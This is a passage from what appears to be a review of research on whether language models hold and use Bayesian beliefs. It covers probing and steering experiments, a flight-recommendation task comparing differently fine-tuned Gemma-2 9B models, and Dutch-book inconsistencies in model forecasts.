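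Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations at the end of each sentence, when the model had read the story but not the question. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances between pairs of emotions in the ratings also had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the activations, compared with 0.71 for a set of unrelated concepts.

Adding a vector for one emotion to the activations changed the ratings, often for other emotions as well as the intended one. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. When the vector came from a probe, changing a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected the change, so Bigelow and colleagues had to change seven layers at once. A vector based on the difference between average activations worked in a single layer.

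The study is therefore evidence that the model represents its own ratings in advance and that these representations influence its answers. It cannot show that the ratings are right or that they change according to Bayes' rule. The averaging also removes the uncertainty that a belief should contain. A model that is sure a story deserves a 5 gets the same score as one that splits its probability equally between 0 and 10.

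### Four requirements for a Bayesian recommender

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) test behaviour, beliefs and the connection between them on a single task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the assistant has to infer these weights.

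The researchers compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B. One had no training on the task. The "Bayes-trained" version had learned to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and the "answer-trained" version had learned to predict the flight the user preferred. In theory, a model that minimized log loss on the users' real choices would also learn the correct Bayesian probabilities, so any difference between the two trained versions comes from what they learned in practice.

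Under the study's four requirements, a model should act like the Bayesian assistant, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs, and turn them into recommendations correctly. The last requirement concerns how the model calculates a decision, not how it updates a belief. The table gives the main results for the two trained versions.

| Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
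|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| KL between exact and decoded beliefs after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| KL between exact and decoded beliefs after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy after implanting a belief | 77% | 52% |
| Matches when the exact formula uses the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |

The untrained version made nearly random recommendations, and probes found little sign of the beliefs in it, which is evidence that the probes were not simply calculating the posterior from a record of the conversation. In the trained versions, the beliefs became decodable in layers 15 to 25. As Bayes' rule requires, changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to how often either trained version matched the assistant.

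The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The answer-trained model's figures were 48% and 26%.

To test whether the models' beliefs affected their recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations for 500 conversations that strongly suggested a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They blended this average into the model's activations at 33 token positions and eight layers. They measured the results with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the implanted belief should change the recommendation and cases where it should not. The Bayes-trained model did well, while the answer-trained model scored close to chance. Blending in a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the belief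 could still be decoded, but changing it no longer changed the recommendation.

For the fourth requirement, the researchers used the exact formula to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs that the probes had decoded. This barely improved on the Bayes-trained model's own recommendations. The answer-trained model gained nine percentage points, so its activations contained information that its recommendations did not fully use. When the researchers implanted the Bayes-trained model's beliefs in the answer-trained model, its balanced accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, still well below 77%.

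These figures support two of the four claims for the Bayes-trained model fairly well: its outputs are mostly right and it represents the belief. They partly support the claim that it uses the belief. But across individual conversations, a more accurate decoded belief did not predict more accurate recommendation probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest this may be because recommendations are hard to get right when the options are nearly equal, even if the belief is correct.

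The task also tests only part of the belief. A flight's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature, so the best recommendation depends only on the average of each weight. An assistant who is certain that the weight on price is −0.5 makes the same recommendation as one who considers −1 and 0 equally likely. Recommendation accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two assistants, even though they have different posteriors and should update differently after the user's next choice.

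### Where stated, implied and decoded beliefs disagree

A model's stated beliefs can contradict one another. If a model gives a 70% chance that a team will win and a 45% chance that it will not, someone could sell it bets on both outcomes for a total of $1.15, but only one bet will pay out $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one is possible whenever probabilities break the basic rules. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether the probabilities of all outcomes added up to one, whether a more demanding event was ever rated more likely than a less demanding one, and whether different descriptions of the same event received the same probability.

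When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the cases. When all the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model can adjust its later answers to fit earlier ones in the same conversation, so this improvement does not show that the answers come from a single underlying belief. A probability stated in one conversation may be a poor predictor of what the model would state in another.

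Implied beliefs also depend on the prompt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the probabilities of the answers drifted before settling, even though the question stayed the same, so neither the initial nor the settled probabilities are obviously the model's belief.

The clearest conflict between decoded and implied beliefs comes from OLMo-2-1B, another model in the 2026 study by Dai and colleagues. A probe recovered the exact HMM belief from the model's activations with a high R², but the model predicted poorly. Replacing its activations with those from another history did not produce the correct forecast for that history, even when the researchers replaced the whole vector. In the last layer, replacing the whole vector reproduces the model's normal forecast for the other history, so the failure there means that this forecast was already wrong, although the network contained the information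 needed to correct it.

The answer-trained flight recommender has a milder form of the same conflict, and so do the small networks that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, in which a belief remained decodable after the answers had largely stopped depending on it. None of these studies asked a model to state its posterior and then compared that statement with both the token probabilities and a decoded belief for the same evidence. In the flight task, a researcher could ask the model how much the user cares about price and compare its answer with the probe's estimate and with the flights it recommends.
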